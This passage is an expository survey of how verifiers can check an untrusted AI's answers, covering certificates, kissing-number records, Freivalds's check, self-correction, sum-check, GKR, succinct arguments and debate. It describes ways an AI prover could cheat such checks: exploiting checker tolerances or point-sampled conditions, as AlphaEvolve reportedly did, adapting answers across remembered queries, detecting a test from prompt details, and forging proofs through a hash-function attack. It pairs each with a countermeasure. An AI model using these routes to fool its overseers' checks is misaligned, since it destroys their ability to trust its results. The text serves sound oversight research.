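Many claims of this kind have manageable proofs. In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016) tested their checker on proofs that 280 formulas from solver competitions are unsatisfiable. It verified all the proofs in about 14 minutes, while a standard checker needed more than a day. Their checker was faster because their proof format lists the earlier conditions that each step uses, in the right order, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. Producing this extra detail takes work, but the verifier can require the prover to do it.

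Every unsatisfiable formula has a short certificate if and only if NP = coNP. If the two classes are equal, there is a proof format in which every unsatisfiable formula has a proof of length polynomial in the formula's length, and a verifier can check it in polynomial time. A verifier could then ask for short evidence that Facebook has no group of 300 mutual friends, or that no better timetable exists, though finding this evidence might be very hard for the AI. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues report that the classes are commonly believed to differ. If they do, then in any proof format the verifier chooses, some true claims of absence will have no short proof.

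### A record that may not be the maximum

The kissing number of a space is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed in 1694 whether it was 12 or 13, and the proof came more than two centuries later (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*). The exact value is known only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24.

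Lin (2026), in *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32–35 and 37–39*, set seven records with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, which designed much of the search and ran it. In dimension 32 the evidence is a list of 1,713 sets of eight coordinates, with no two sets sharing more than four. A known construction turns this list into the positions of 352,320 balls. A program then tests all 62 billion pairs of balls for overlap, using whole numbers to avoid rounding errors. Lin writes that the results "do not depend on trusting the assistant". The search ran for about a day and a half on 760 processor cores and a laptop, but a laptop can check all seven records in about five minutes.

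The check proves that 352,320 balls fit, but it doesn't rule out fitting more. The best proven upper limit in dimension 32 is 3,162,316, about nine times as high. Less than a month earlier, Yang and colleagues' AI system had raised the record to 347,584, and that configuration passed its checks too. If an AI calls such a configuration the best possible, the verifier should accept only that it exists.

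This isn't because AI systems are bad at proving limits. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) built their experiments around AlphaEvolve, an AI system designed to find good examples, not to prove bounds on all examples. Upper limits need a different kind of evidence, which sometimes exists. *New upper bounds for average kissing numbers* (2026) settles a related quantity in dimensions 8 and 24: the highest average number of contacts per ball in a finite arrangement of balls of any sizes. Its evidence is a set of exact polynomials that satisfy certain inequalities. These polynomials play the same role as the workshop's multipliers.

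### How certificates fail

A certificate can be valid for the wrong specification. McConnell and colleagues mention a checker for sorting programs that tests only whether the output is in order, so it would accept a sorted list of the wrong items. Their check on shortest distances has a less obvious flaw. It accepts a table of distances from a starting town if the start has distance 0, no road offers a shortcut, and each other town's distance equals a neighbour's distance plus the length of the road from that neighbour. This is sound if every road has a positive length. But suppose a road of length 1 leads from the start to town U, and roads of length 0 connect U and V in both directions. A table that gives both towns a distance of 0 will pass, because each town's distance equals the other's plus 0, although the true distances are 1. Similarly, the proof for 7825 would be worthless if the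 formula didn't express the question about triples. Heule and colleagues generated the formula with 19 lines of code, which a person can check by hand.

The checking program can also be faulty. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which AI agents compete to improve mathematical records and can run the public checkers. For the kissing number in dimension 11, agents reduced the overlap between balls to about $10^{-50}$. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, too few to distinguish this from no overlap, so the organisers had to upgrade the checker to 80 digits. One agent then replaced the approximate values with exact ones and obtained a valid arrangement of 594 balls, which later work extended to 604.

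*Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026) reports that optimisation software tends to violate the limits by as much as the checker tolerates, and that some of the paper's own improvements were about as small as the usual tolerance. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit checkers that tested only selected points for a condition that had to hold everywhere. Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) converts its final solution to fractions and replaces each logarithm with a bound that cannot make the result look better than it is.

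Who writes the checker also matters. Claude wrote Lin's verification programs as well as much of the search, so a sceptic should test the published lists with an independent program. In *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026), an AI agent also wrote the verification program, and the human author checked its code. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues formally proved a version of their checker correct and used it to verify the 200-terabyte proof.

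Finally, the evidence may be sound but too large for the verifier to process. Regenerating and checking the proof for 7825 would take a 15-core laptop about 80 days, if its cores were as fast as those of the original cluster. Spot checks can't replace a full check, because a single invalid step can invalidate the whole proof.

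## Testing a program on random inputs and correcting its errors

Random checks work much better on matrix multiplication than on long proofs. A check that uses a few random numbers can detect a single wrong entry among a hundred million, and the AI doesn't have to supply any evidence beyond its answer.

### Checking a matrix product

An AI receives two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C as their product. To check it, the verifier picks a list r of n random zeros and ones, computes Br, A(Br) and Cr, and rejects C if the last two differ. This is Freivalds's check, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. A correct C always passes, because A(Br) = (AB)r. Here is a small example:

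$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad AB=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\10&8\end{pmatrix}$$

If the AI returns 9 instead of the 8, r = (1, 1) gives A(Br) = (8, 18) but Cr = (8, 19), so the verifier rejects the product. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (4, 10), so the verifier accepts the wrong product.

A wrong product of any size passes one round with probability at most 1/2. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives the short proof and applies it to a product from a language model. Let D = AB − C. Since C is wrong, D has some nonzero entry $D_{jk}$. The j-th entry of Dr is

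$$(Dr)_j = D_{jk}\,r_k + s,$$

where s depends only on the other entries of r. Once those are settled, $r_k = 0$ gives s and $r_k = 1$ gives $s + D_{jk}$. These are different numbers, so at most one of them is zero, and $r_k$ is a fair coin toss.

For n = 10,000, the schoolbook method of computing AB takes about $10^{12}$ multiplications. One round of the check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes at most $3 \times 10^8$. Twenty rounds take at most $6 \times 10^9$, or 0.6% of the work, and accept a wrong product with probability at most $2^{-20}$, just under one in a million. If the arithmetic takes place in a finite field F, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime, the verifier can draw the entries of r from the whole field. One round then accepts a wrong product with probability at most 1/|F|, as *Maverick* (2026) notes, so one round is enough if the prime is large.

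The AI must commit to C before the verifier picks r. If it knew that r was (1, 0), it could write anything in the second column. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore freezes the product first and lets later steps read only the frozen copy, so nobody can substitute another matrix after the check. The paper also warns that for small matrices the check may take more work than the multiplication itself, and it leaves the check off in every configuration it evaluates. The randomness seems hard to avoid. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2024) calls it a longstanding challenge to verify a product without randomness and still be faster than multiplication.

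### Program checkers

Freivalds's check does not query the AI again, but for other problems the verifier can learn more by running the same program on further inputs. Manuel Blum proposed this idea in the 1980s and developed it with Sampath Kannan in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995).

Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, quote Blum's original definition. A program checker for a problem receives a program P, an input x and a number k that sets the confidence. With probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$, the checker must output "correct" if P is right on every input and "buggy" if P is wrong on x. If P is right on x but wrong on some other input, either output is allowed. A verdict of "correct" therefore applies only to P's answer on x, not to P as a whole. Gutfreund, Healy and colleagues (2007), in *A (De)constructive Approach to Program Checking*,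 describe this as considering correctness "on an input by input basis".

The definition alone would allow a useless checker that solves the problem with a trusted program and compares the answers. Kompella and Adleman rule this out by requiring the checker's own running time, not counting the time P spends answering, to grow more slowly than the time needed to solve the problem. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) points out another benefit of this rule. A second program written for the same job may well contain the same mistake as the first, but a checker that is much faster than any solver must work differently.

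Kompella and Adleman built a checker for computing $a^b$ modulo m, the operation behind RSA encryption. The checker uses the identity $a^b \cdot a^f = a^{b+f}$. If P is wrong on b but right on most other exponents, it will usually be right on both f and b + f for a random f, so its three answers will not satisfy the identity. Before using this test, the checker has to establish that P is right on most exponents. It starts with exponents small enough to compute directly, then uses P's tested answers to test exponents twice as long, and so on up to the length of b.

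The checker is "fast" in the theoretical sense because its number of multiplications grows only with log log b and log log m, while that of the best known direct method grows with log b, the length of the exponent. But for an ordinary RSA computation, repeating the work takes fewer multiplications than checking it this way. With a 2,048-bit exponent, the direct method takes about 3,000 multiplications, and the published checker takes more than 10,000 to keep its chance of error below one in a million.

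### The linearity test and self-correction

Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a general method for functions that satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). One example is the remainder of x after division by a fixed number R, with the results added modulo R. Their linearity test picks random x and y and checks whether the program P satisfies P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). This takes three queries, the fewest possible (Moshkovitz, 2016, *Linearity Testing*).

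The bound is simple when the inputs are strings of bits, the output is a single bit, and addition is done without carrying. In that case, a program that differs from every linear function on at least 5% of inputs fails each round with probability at least 5%, so it passes 270 rounds with probability less than one in a million.

Passing the test shows only that P is close to some linear function, which may be the wrong one. A program that always outputs 0 passes every round, because 0 + 0 = 0. For remainders, Warmbrand's summary of the method also includes a neighbour test, which checks that P(z + 1) = P(z) + 1 for random z and immediately rejects the program that always outputs 0.

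Once the verifier knows that P is right on most inputs, it can recover the right answer on any input. To find f(x), it picks a random r and computes

$$P(x + r) - P(r).$$

This equals f(x) whenever P is right on both x + r and r. If P is wrong on 5% of inputs, each of the two queries has a 5% chance of returning a wrong answer, so the result is wrong at most 10% of the time. The verifier repeats this with fresh random numbers and takes the most common result. With 21 independent repetitions, the chance that a majority (at least 11) are wrong is about one in a million.

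Theoretical computer scientists call this self-correction. It works even if P is always wrong on x, because the verifier never relies on P's answer to x itself, and r and x + r are each uniformly random whatever x is. A saboteur who has corrupted the program on one important input, or on 5% of inputs, gains almost nothing. Language model researchers also use "self-correction" for a model revising its own answer, which has no such guarantee.

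The method also works for multiplication, but it takes many calls to P. To compute xy modulo R, the verifier splits x and y into two random parts each, asks P for the four products of the parts and adds them up. With the settings that Warmbrand gives, the test passes programs that are wrong on at most 1 input in 864 and fails those that are wrong on at least 1 in 16. Programs with error rates in between can pass or fail. For an error probability of one in a million, the test takes about 53,500 calls to P. The test is run only once, but each corrected product then takes about 660 more calls. The verifier itself mainly does additions and comparisons, so the AI does nearly all of the work.

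### Correcting the permanent

Richard Lipton extended self-correction from linear functions to polynomials. His best-known example is the permanent, the relative of the determinant with no minus signs. The permanent of an n × n matrix is a polynomial of degree n in the matrix's entries. To find the permanent of M, working modulo a prime larger than n + 1, the verifier picks a random matrix X and considers

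$$g(k) = \operatorname{perm}(M + kX).$$

The function g is a polynomial in k of degree at most n, and g(0) is the answer. For any nonzero k, M + kX is a uniformly random matrix. So the verifier asks the program for g(1), g(2), …, g(n + 1), which determine the polynomial, and uses them to compute g(0).

For instance, let

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

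The program should return g(1) = 18, g(2) = 28 and g(3) = 40. For any polynomial g of degree 2, g(0) = 3g(1) − 3g(2) + g(3), which here gives 54 − 84 + 40 = 10. This matches the permanent of M, which is 1·4 + 2·3 = 10.

All n + 1 answers must be right, so the program needs to be more accurate than in the linear case. For a 20 × 20 matrix, the verifier asks 21 questions. If the program is wrong on at most 1 matrix in 63, all 21 answers are right at least two-thirds of the time. Repeating the process and taking a majority vote then reduces the chance of a wrong result.

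Feigenbaum and Fortnow note in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets* that the permanent is therefore about as hard to compute on average as in the worst case. If an AI could compute it efficiently for nearly all matrices, this procedure would compute it efficiently for every matrix.

### Which tasks have this structure

All these corrections depend on random self-reducibility. A function f has this property if a verifier can turn any input x into a few random inputs $y_1, \dots, y_k$ and then efficiently compute f(x) from the values $f(y_1), \dots, f(y_k)$. The distribution of each $y_i$, taken alone, must depend only on the length of x.

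Nearly all the functions known to have this property are algebraic. Besides remainders and the permanent, they include products of integers, of polynomials and of matrices over a finite field, as well as exponentiation modulo m. NP-complete problems such as Clique and 3-SAT probably lack the property, at least in its simpler form, where the verifier chooses all its questions before seeing any answers. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that if any NP-complete problem had this simpler form, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of classes built on top of NP, would collapse to its third level, which most complexity theorists don't expect. The result doesn't rule out program checkers for these problems, but it means they would need, in the paper's words, "radically different techniques".

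Nobody knows of a comparable method for essays and plans. The council that asked about charging drivers would have to turn its question into questions about random cities, none of which revealed anything about its own city, and then calculate the right policy from the answers. There is no known way to add a random city to a real one and then subtract its effect from the advice.

Asking the same question in 21 different wordings lacks the step that makes self-correction work, because every wording is still about the same city. If the AI is wrong because it overestimates how many drivers will switch to buses, it will probably be wrong in all 21 answers, and so will the majority answer.

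### When the program remembers earlier questions

The guarantees assume that P is a fixed function, whose answer to a question doesn't depend on earlier questions. An AI that remembers the conversation breaks this assumption. After seeing r and then x + r, it can subtract one from the other to find x. It can then answer truthfully about r and add 1 to its answer about x + r, so that all 21 votes are for f(x) + 1. Shuffling the questions helps only briefly, because the AI will notice that the same difference, x, keeps appearing. It can also answer correctly throughout the linearity test and start cheating afterwards.

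*Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1989) addresses this problem. One remedy is to prevent the answers from depending on each other. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) describes a weak device that sends r to one powerful computer and x + r to another. If the two computers can't communicate, neither gets any information about x. With a language model, the verifier could put each question to a fresh copy, or rewind the model so that it retains nothing from earlier questions. The prompts should contain only the input, so that a single question from the test looks the same as a single question from the correction. A date or a question number might reveal whether the model is being tested.

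The simplest remedy is often to ask the AI for a program instead of answers. The verifier can run the program on its own computer, without access to a clock or a network, and reset it before every call. The AI may have written the program with bad intentions, but it can't change the program in response to the questions. Freivalds's check needs no such precautions, because the verifier asks the AI nothing more after receiving C.

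### Applications to neural networks

A customer who pays a company to run a large neural network can't see whether the company ran that network or a cheaper one. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of matrix products, so Freivalds's check is an obvious candidate for verifying it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on verifying what language models compute, includes the check as a lightweight diagnostic and points out two limits. The auditor needs the network's weights, which the company may want to keep secret, or some other evidence about them. The usual error bound also assumes exact arithmetic, but networks normally round their numbers, so an auditor has to tolerate small differences and can miss small errors.

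*Maverick* shows that the check takes about as much work as the multiplication itself when a network multiplies a matrix by a single vector, as it does when generating text for one user a word at a time. If the matrix stays the same, the verifier can avoid this by keeping r secret and computing $r^{\mathsf T}A$ once. It can then check any claim that Ab = c by comparing $(r^{\mathsf T}A)b$ with $r^{\mathsf T}c$, which takes only 2n multiplications.

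Networks also apply other operations between the matrix products. *Range-Arithmetic* (2025) covers both, using cryptographic methods and a test that compares polynomials at random points. But even a perfect check of this kind shows only that the company ran the network correctly, so bad advice about a land tax would still pass if the network produced it.

Erata and colleagues, whose coauthors include Shafi Goldwasser, a founder of the theory of random self-reducibility, automated the search for self-reductions, which experts had previously derived by hand. Their system, in which language models propose ways to form the random questions, found self-reductions for 64 of 80 functions from science and machine learning. A simpler version without language models found 43. One of its discoveries was the first known self-reduction for the sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, which many neural networks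 use. With a = σ(x + r) and b = σ(r), it amounts to

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{a(1-b)}{a + b - 2ab}.$$

The formula is exact, but a computer's implementation of it is less secure than the remainder example. No distribution is uniform over all real numbers, so x + r can reveal something about x, and rounding errors grow when a and b are close to 0 or 1. The 80 functions are also individual building blocks, and a self-reduction for the sigmoid doesn't provide one for a trained network that contains millions of sigmoids.

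*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) uses random self-reducibility to study what transformers, the networks behind current language models, can do without writing out their reasoning. The task is to combine a long sequence of operations $g_1, \dots, g_n$, such as shuffles of a few cards, into a single one. The proof disguises the sequence by replacing each $g_i$ with $h_{i-1}^{-1} g_i h_i$, where the h's are random. When the disguised operations are combined, neighbouring h's cancel, leaving $h_0^{-1}(g_1 \cdots g_n)h_n$, from which the answer is easy to recover. The proof uses this disguise to turn a circuit that does well enough on random sequences into one that is right on every sequence, which contradicts a standard type of assumption about what such circuits can compute. A verifier could use the same disguise to correct a language model's answers, but would gain nothing because disguising the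 sequence takes about 2n combinations, while working out the answer directly takes n − 1.

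## Verifying a long computation by questioning one prover

Some true claims have no known short certificate, but a verifier can still confirm many of them by asking questions that the prover could answer reliably only if the claim were true.

### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. An AI can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by supplying the relabelling. Proving that they are not isomorphic is harder. Sometimes a simple difference, such as the number of lines, is enough, but nobody knows a type of short certificate that works for every pair. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is still open whether graph non-isomorphism belongs to NP.

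Graph non-isomorphism has a simple interactive proof. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs by coin toss, relabels its points at random and asks the prover which graph it started from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, the relabeled graph matches only one of them, and a powerful enough prover can always tell which. If they are isomorphic, the relabeled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess. A false claim that the graphs are not isomorphic therefore passes one round with probability 1/2 and 24 rounds with probability $2^{-24}$, about one in 17 million.

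For example, one graph might be a ring of six points, and the other might be two separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, with two lines at every point. An AI that receives a shuffled graph can look for a triangle. If it finds one, the verifier must have started from the second graph.

The verifier must keep its coin toss secret, because an AI that could read the verifier's memory or predict its random numbers could convince it that two copies of the same graph are different. Nobody else can rely on a record of the conversation, because a dishonest verifier could have told the AI the answers in advance.

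### The sum-check protocol

In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published a protocol for checking the sum of a polynomial's values over all inputs of zeros and ones. With v variables there are $2^v$ such inputs, so adding up the values directly soon becomes impossible. A small example shows how the protocol avoids this:

$$g(x_1,x_2,x_3) = 2x_1^3 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$$

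The eight values of g add up to 12. All arithmetic here is modulo the prime 101.

An honest prover first leaves $x_1$ open and adds up g over the other two variables, which gives the polynomial

$$s_1(X) = 8X^3 + 2X + 1.$$

The verifier checks that $s_1(0) + s_1(1) = 1 + 11 = 12$. The prover might have invented a polynomial to fit the claimed total, so the verifier picks a random number, say 2, and computes $s_1(2) = 69$. The prover must now show that $g(2, x_2, x_3)$ adds up to 69, which is the same kind of claim with one fewer variable. After two more rounds, no variables are left, and the verifier can check the final claim by evaluating $g$ at the three random numbers.

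Now suppose the prover claims the total is 13. It can't send the true polynomial, because that gives 12, so it sends $8X^3 + 3X + 1$, which gives 1 + 12 = 13. The verifier's random numbers are 2, 5 and 4.

| Round | True polynomial | Prover's polynomial | Random number | True value | Prover's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8X^3 + 2X + 1$ | $8X^3 + 3X + 1$ | 2 | 69 | 71 |
| 2 | $X + 34$ | $3X + 34$ | 5 | 39 | 49 |
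| 3 | $7X + 16$ | $17X + 16$ | 4 | 44 | 84 |

In each round the prover's polynomial passes the check on its values at 0 and 1, but the prover must then defend another false claim. In the second round, for instance, it has to justify 71 when the true value is 69. At the end the verifier computes g(2, 5, 4) = 16 + 8 + 20 = 44 and rejects because the result is not 84.

The prover would have escaped if the first random number had been 0, where both polynomials equal 1. It would then have had a true claim to prove, and could have answered honestly from there on. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points, because their difference has at most d roots. In a field F, a false claim therefore turns into a true one with probability at most d/|F| in each round. Over v rounds,

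$$\Pr[\text{the verifier accepts a false total}] \le \frac{v\,d}{|F|}.$$

In the example this bound is 3 · 3/101, or about 9%. A larger prime makes it negligible. Shu and colleagues use $2^{61} - 1$, which lowers the bound to about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. With 400 variables and degree 5, the sum has $2^{400}$ terms, but the bound is still below $2^{-50}$.

The verifier can reveal each random number only after the prover has sent its polynomial. A prover that knew the number would be 2 could choose a polynomial that gives a total of 13 and still has the true value 69 at 2. The verifier must also reject any polynomial whose degree is too high, because such a polynomial could agree with the true one at many more points.

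### IP = PSPACE

A prover can use sum-check to give evidence that something doesn't exist. To turn a logical formula into a polynomial, the prover and verifier replace "A and B" with ab, "not A" with 1 − a, and "A or B" with 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where 1 means true and 0 means false. The polynomial equals 1 for each assignment that satisfies the formula and 0 for every other assignment, so its sum over all assignments is the number of solutions. If the prime is larger than the number of assignments, the prover can show that there are no solutions by proving that the sum is 0. In principle, a school could use this to confirm that no timetable satisfies its rules, and Facebook could use it to confirm that no 300 of its users are all friends with one another.

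Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE. If IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier, his theorem, published in 1992, is

$$\mathsf{IP} = \mathsf{PSPACE}.$$

One half of the theorem is that interactive proofs can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer with a polynomial amount of memory can go through all possible conversations one at a time and work out the best prover's chance of success. For the other half, the verifier has to check claims such as "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a move that wins". The protocol translates "for every" into a product of two values and "there is" into the expression for "or". Each of these steps can double the polynomial's degree, so Shamir's proof adds rounds that reduce the degree without changing the values at 0 and 1. A verifier can then check that a player has a winning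 strategy in Hex without seeing the strategy.

The proof needs an explicit formula for the computation, so it fails when the computation consults an oracle, as Chen, Kalai and Xi point out in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026).

Sum-check can also require the prover to do far more than know the answer. To prove by sum-check that the numbers up to 7825 have no valid division into two groups, a prover would have to compute sums over roughly $2^{6500}$ assignments, with some variables set to random numbers instead of 0 or 1. There is no known way to get these sums from Heule and colleagues' 200-terabyte proof.

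Shu and colleagues tested whether AI agents can act as honest provers. They gave ten models true claims to prove. The models had ten minutes per claim and could write code. Forty of the tasks required an interactive proof, such as sum-check, Shamir's protocol or a proof of graph non-isomorphism. Each of these tasks had a hidden structure that made an efficient solution possible. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol did best, with 24 successes in the main test and an average of 21 over three runs. Claude 5 Opus succeeded 18 times and Kimi K3 only 3 times.

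Some failures had little to do with mathematics. In 45% of its runs, the smaller model GPT-5.6-Terra made mistakes following the protocol or using its tools. It succeeded on 9 tasks without help and on 22 when the prompt explained how each problem was built and suggested a strategy. As with certificates, a failed proof doesn't mean that the claim is false.

### Provers that run in polynomial time

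In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum published a protocol, now called GKR, for circuits of addition and multiplication gates arranged in layers. Each gate combines two values from the layer below, and the bottom layer holds the input. For a circuit with S gates, L layers and n inputs, an honest prover needs only time polynomial in S. The verifier's time is n multiplied by a polynomial in L and log S, according to *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026).

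The protocol starts from the claimed output and works down to the input. Write $V_i(z)$ for the value of gate z in layer i. Then

$$V_i(z) = \sum_{u,w}\Big[\mathrm{add}_i(z,u,w)\big(V_{i+1}(u)+V_{i+1}(w)\big) + \mathrm{mult}_i(z,u,w)\,V_{i+1}(u)\,V_{i+1}(w)\Big],$$

where $\mathrm{add}_i$ is 1 if gate z adds the values of gates u and w, and 0 otherwise, and $\mathrm{mult}_i$ does the same for multiplication. The gates' labels are strings of zeros and ones, so once polynomials replace these functions, the verifier can use sum-check. This reduces a claim about one layer to claims about two values in the next. The protocol merges them into a single claim and repeats the procedure. The final claim concerns only the input, which the verifier already has.

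A circuit with a billion gates might have 100 layers of ten million gates each. Each gate's label has 24 bits, so a pair of labels gives 48 variables. Each variable takes one round, so the 100 layers take 4,800 rounds. The prover sends three numbers in each round and a few dozen more per layer to merge the claims. In total, it sends fewer than 20,000 numbers to prove the result of a billion operations.

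The verifier saves the most work when the computation is wide and shallow, because the verifier's work grows with the number of layers. The wiring must also follow a regular pattern, or the verifier would have to read the whole circuit to evaluate $\mathrm{add}_i$ and $\mathrm{mult}_i$. Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum later found efficient proofs with a constant number of rounds for polynomial-time computations that use limited memory, even if they take many sequential steps.

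### Short proofs that rest on cryptography

A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is a written proof that a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen bits. By the PCP theorem of 1992, every "yes" answer to a problem in NP has such a proof, of polynomial length. The number of bits the verifier reads doesn't grow with the size of the problem. The verifier rejects a false claim with probability at least 1/2, and repeated checks bring this close to 1. Spot checks on an ordinary proof can miss a single invalid step, but a PCP encodes the proof so that no string can pass most of the checks if the claim is false. The AI acting as prover must fix the whole string before the verifier chooses which bits to read, because if it supplied bits on request, it could make up each one to pass the check.

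In a succinct cryptographic argument, the prover must fix the string without sending it. In Joe Kilian's version, the prover applies a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and sends the fingerprint of the whole PCP. When the verifier asks for particular bits, the prover returns them with a short chain of hashes that ties them to the fingerprint. Silvio Micali removed the need for back-and-forth by deriving the verifier's random choices from the fingerprint, so anyone can check the finished proof later. Chen and colleagues report that descendants of these schemes, known as SNARGs or SNARKs, are already widely used in practice.

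Succinct arguments have a weaker form of soundness than sum-check and GKR. Sum-check and GKR have statistical soundness, which holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Succinct arguments have only computational soundness, which fails if the prover can, for example, find two strings with the same fingerprint. Nobody has proved that this is hard for the hash functions in use. The AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis led Guan and colleagues to doubt hardness assumptions as a foundation for overseeing AI. Its algorithm is too slow in practice to break those hash functions, but the refutation shows that a long-standing hardness assumption can be false. An AI that privately discovered a practical attack on a hash function could forge proofs that pass every check, so an interactive proof is safer when the verifier has the time and resources to question the prover.

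### Models that prove their own answers

The theory guarantees that an honest prover exists, but a developer still has to train a model to act as one. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines a self-proving model as one that usually gives a correct answer and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. The verifier is a program that people have proved sound, unlike the trained verifier in Kirchner and colleagues' experiments. If the model convinces the verifier on a fraction β of inputs, and the verifier's soundness error is s, then the model is correct on at least a fraction β − s of all inputs. For a single input, soundness gives a stronger guarantee than any accuracy score, because the verifier rejects a wrong answer with probability at least 1 − s, however rare or unusual the input.

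The researchers trained a small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The proof consists of two further whole numbers. For 84 and 30, the model should answer 6 and supply −1 and 3, because

$$(-1)\cdot 84 + 3\cdot 30 = 6.$$

The verifier checks this equation and confirms that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must divide the left-hand side, so none can be larger than 6. The soundness error is zero. Because the verifier asks no questions, this is an ordinary certificate, the simplest kind of interactive proof.

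| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The second model was right almost every time, but a verifier that required proof would have rejected nearly 40% of its answers. Rewarding the model for accepted proofs helped slowly, over four million training steps. Showing it the first steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding such proofs, worked much better and took only 100,000 training steps. The model also proved some answers that needed more steps of the algorithm than its examples contained, so it had learned to do more than copy them.

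This demonstration is not yet useful in practice, since any computer can run Euclid's algorithm on four-digit numbers. Each task also needs its own model, and someone must first design a sound verifier for the task.

### Proving that a network was run correctly

In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), a proof of inference certifies that a given model produces a given output from a given input, but not that the output is right. Suppose a network wrongly answers that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 3. Its owner can still supply a valid proof of inference, because the network did produce that answer. But the owner can't prove 3 correct by writing it as a sum of whole-number multiples of 84 and 30, because every such sum is a multiple of 6. The answer 6 can be proved this way, since 6 divides both numbers and equals −1 × 84 + 3 × 30, and the proof holds even if nobody knows which network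 gave the answer.

A proof of inference is useful when the customer has reason to trust a particular model. It stops a company from substituting a cheaper one, and it lets the customer apply a measured accuracy, such as the 99.8% above, to inputs like those in the test. It can't show whether the model's answer to a particular input is among the 0.2% that are wrong.

Such proofs also have to handle a network's rounding, because GKR and most of its successors compute exactly in a finite field. Das and colleagues explain that existing systems convert the numbers and prove the result of the converted computation, which does not directly show how close the output is to the exact one. Their version of GKR lets both parties round. The verifier always accepts an honest proof if the claimed output is within a small distance of the exact one, and almost always rejects if it is beyond a larger distance,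 but neither outcome is guaranteed in between.

The prover does most of the computation. In Das and colleagues' protocol, it needs on the order of S log S operations to compute its messages, in addition to running the circuit. Guan and colleagues measured the 60-fold overhead on a majority vote, not a neural network. If the same ratio applied to a language model, an answer that took ten seconds to generate would take ten minutes to prove on the same hardware. Protocols designed for matrix products can reduce the overhead, but a customer who has the weights and enough computing power may find it cheaper to run the model again than to pay for a proof.

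A developer may instead want to prove a model's average accuracy. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how an auditor can check such a claim while doing little of the grading. Suppose the auditor draws 10,000 questions, and the developer marks all the model's answers and reports that 9,500 are right. If only 9,400 are right, at least 100 of the marks are wrong. Each answer the auditor regrades at random then has at least a 1% chance of exposing a wrong mark, so regrading 460 answers will expose one with a probability of about 99%. The auditor usually still has to draw many questions, because a small sample doesn't determine the average precisely enough. The protocols still work when graders disagree, provided that their average disagreement is less than half the gap between the errors the auditor will accept and those the auditor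 must catch.

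## Debate between two AIs when answers rest on human judgment

Suppose a company asks an AI to draft a contract with 400 clauses, and the contract is acceptable if a good lawyer would approve every clause. A program could apply this rule only by asking a lawyer about each clause. Complexity theorists would call the lawyer an oracle, a source of answers that a computation can consult but not inspect. A database or a laboratory measurement can also serve as an oracle.

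### Why sum-check fails with a lawyer

A theorem relativizes if it remains true when all parties can consult an arbitrary oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. Its proof uses sum-check, which replaces zeros and ones with random numbers. If the oracle is a lawyer who judges clauses encoded as zeros and ones, the lawyer cannot judge an encoding that contains a 57. A different proof would not solve this, because for a randomly chosen oracle, interactive proofs with one prover almost certainly cannot verify everything in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the PCP theorem also fails when the computation consults an oracle.

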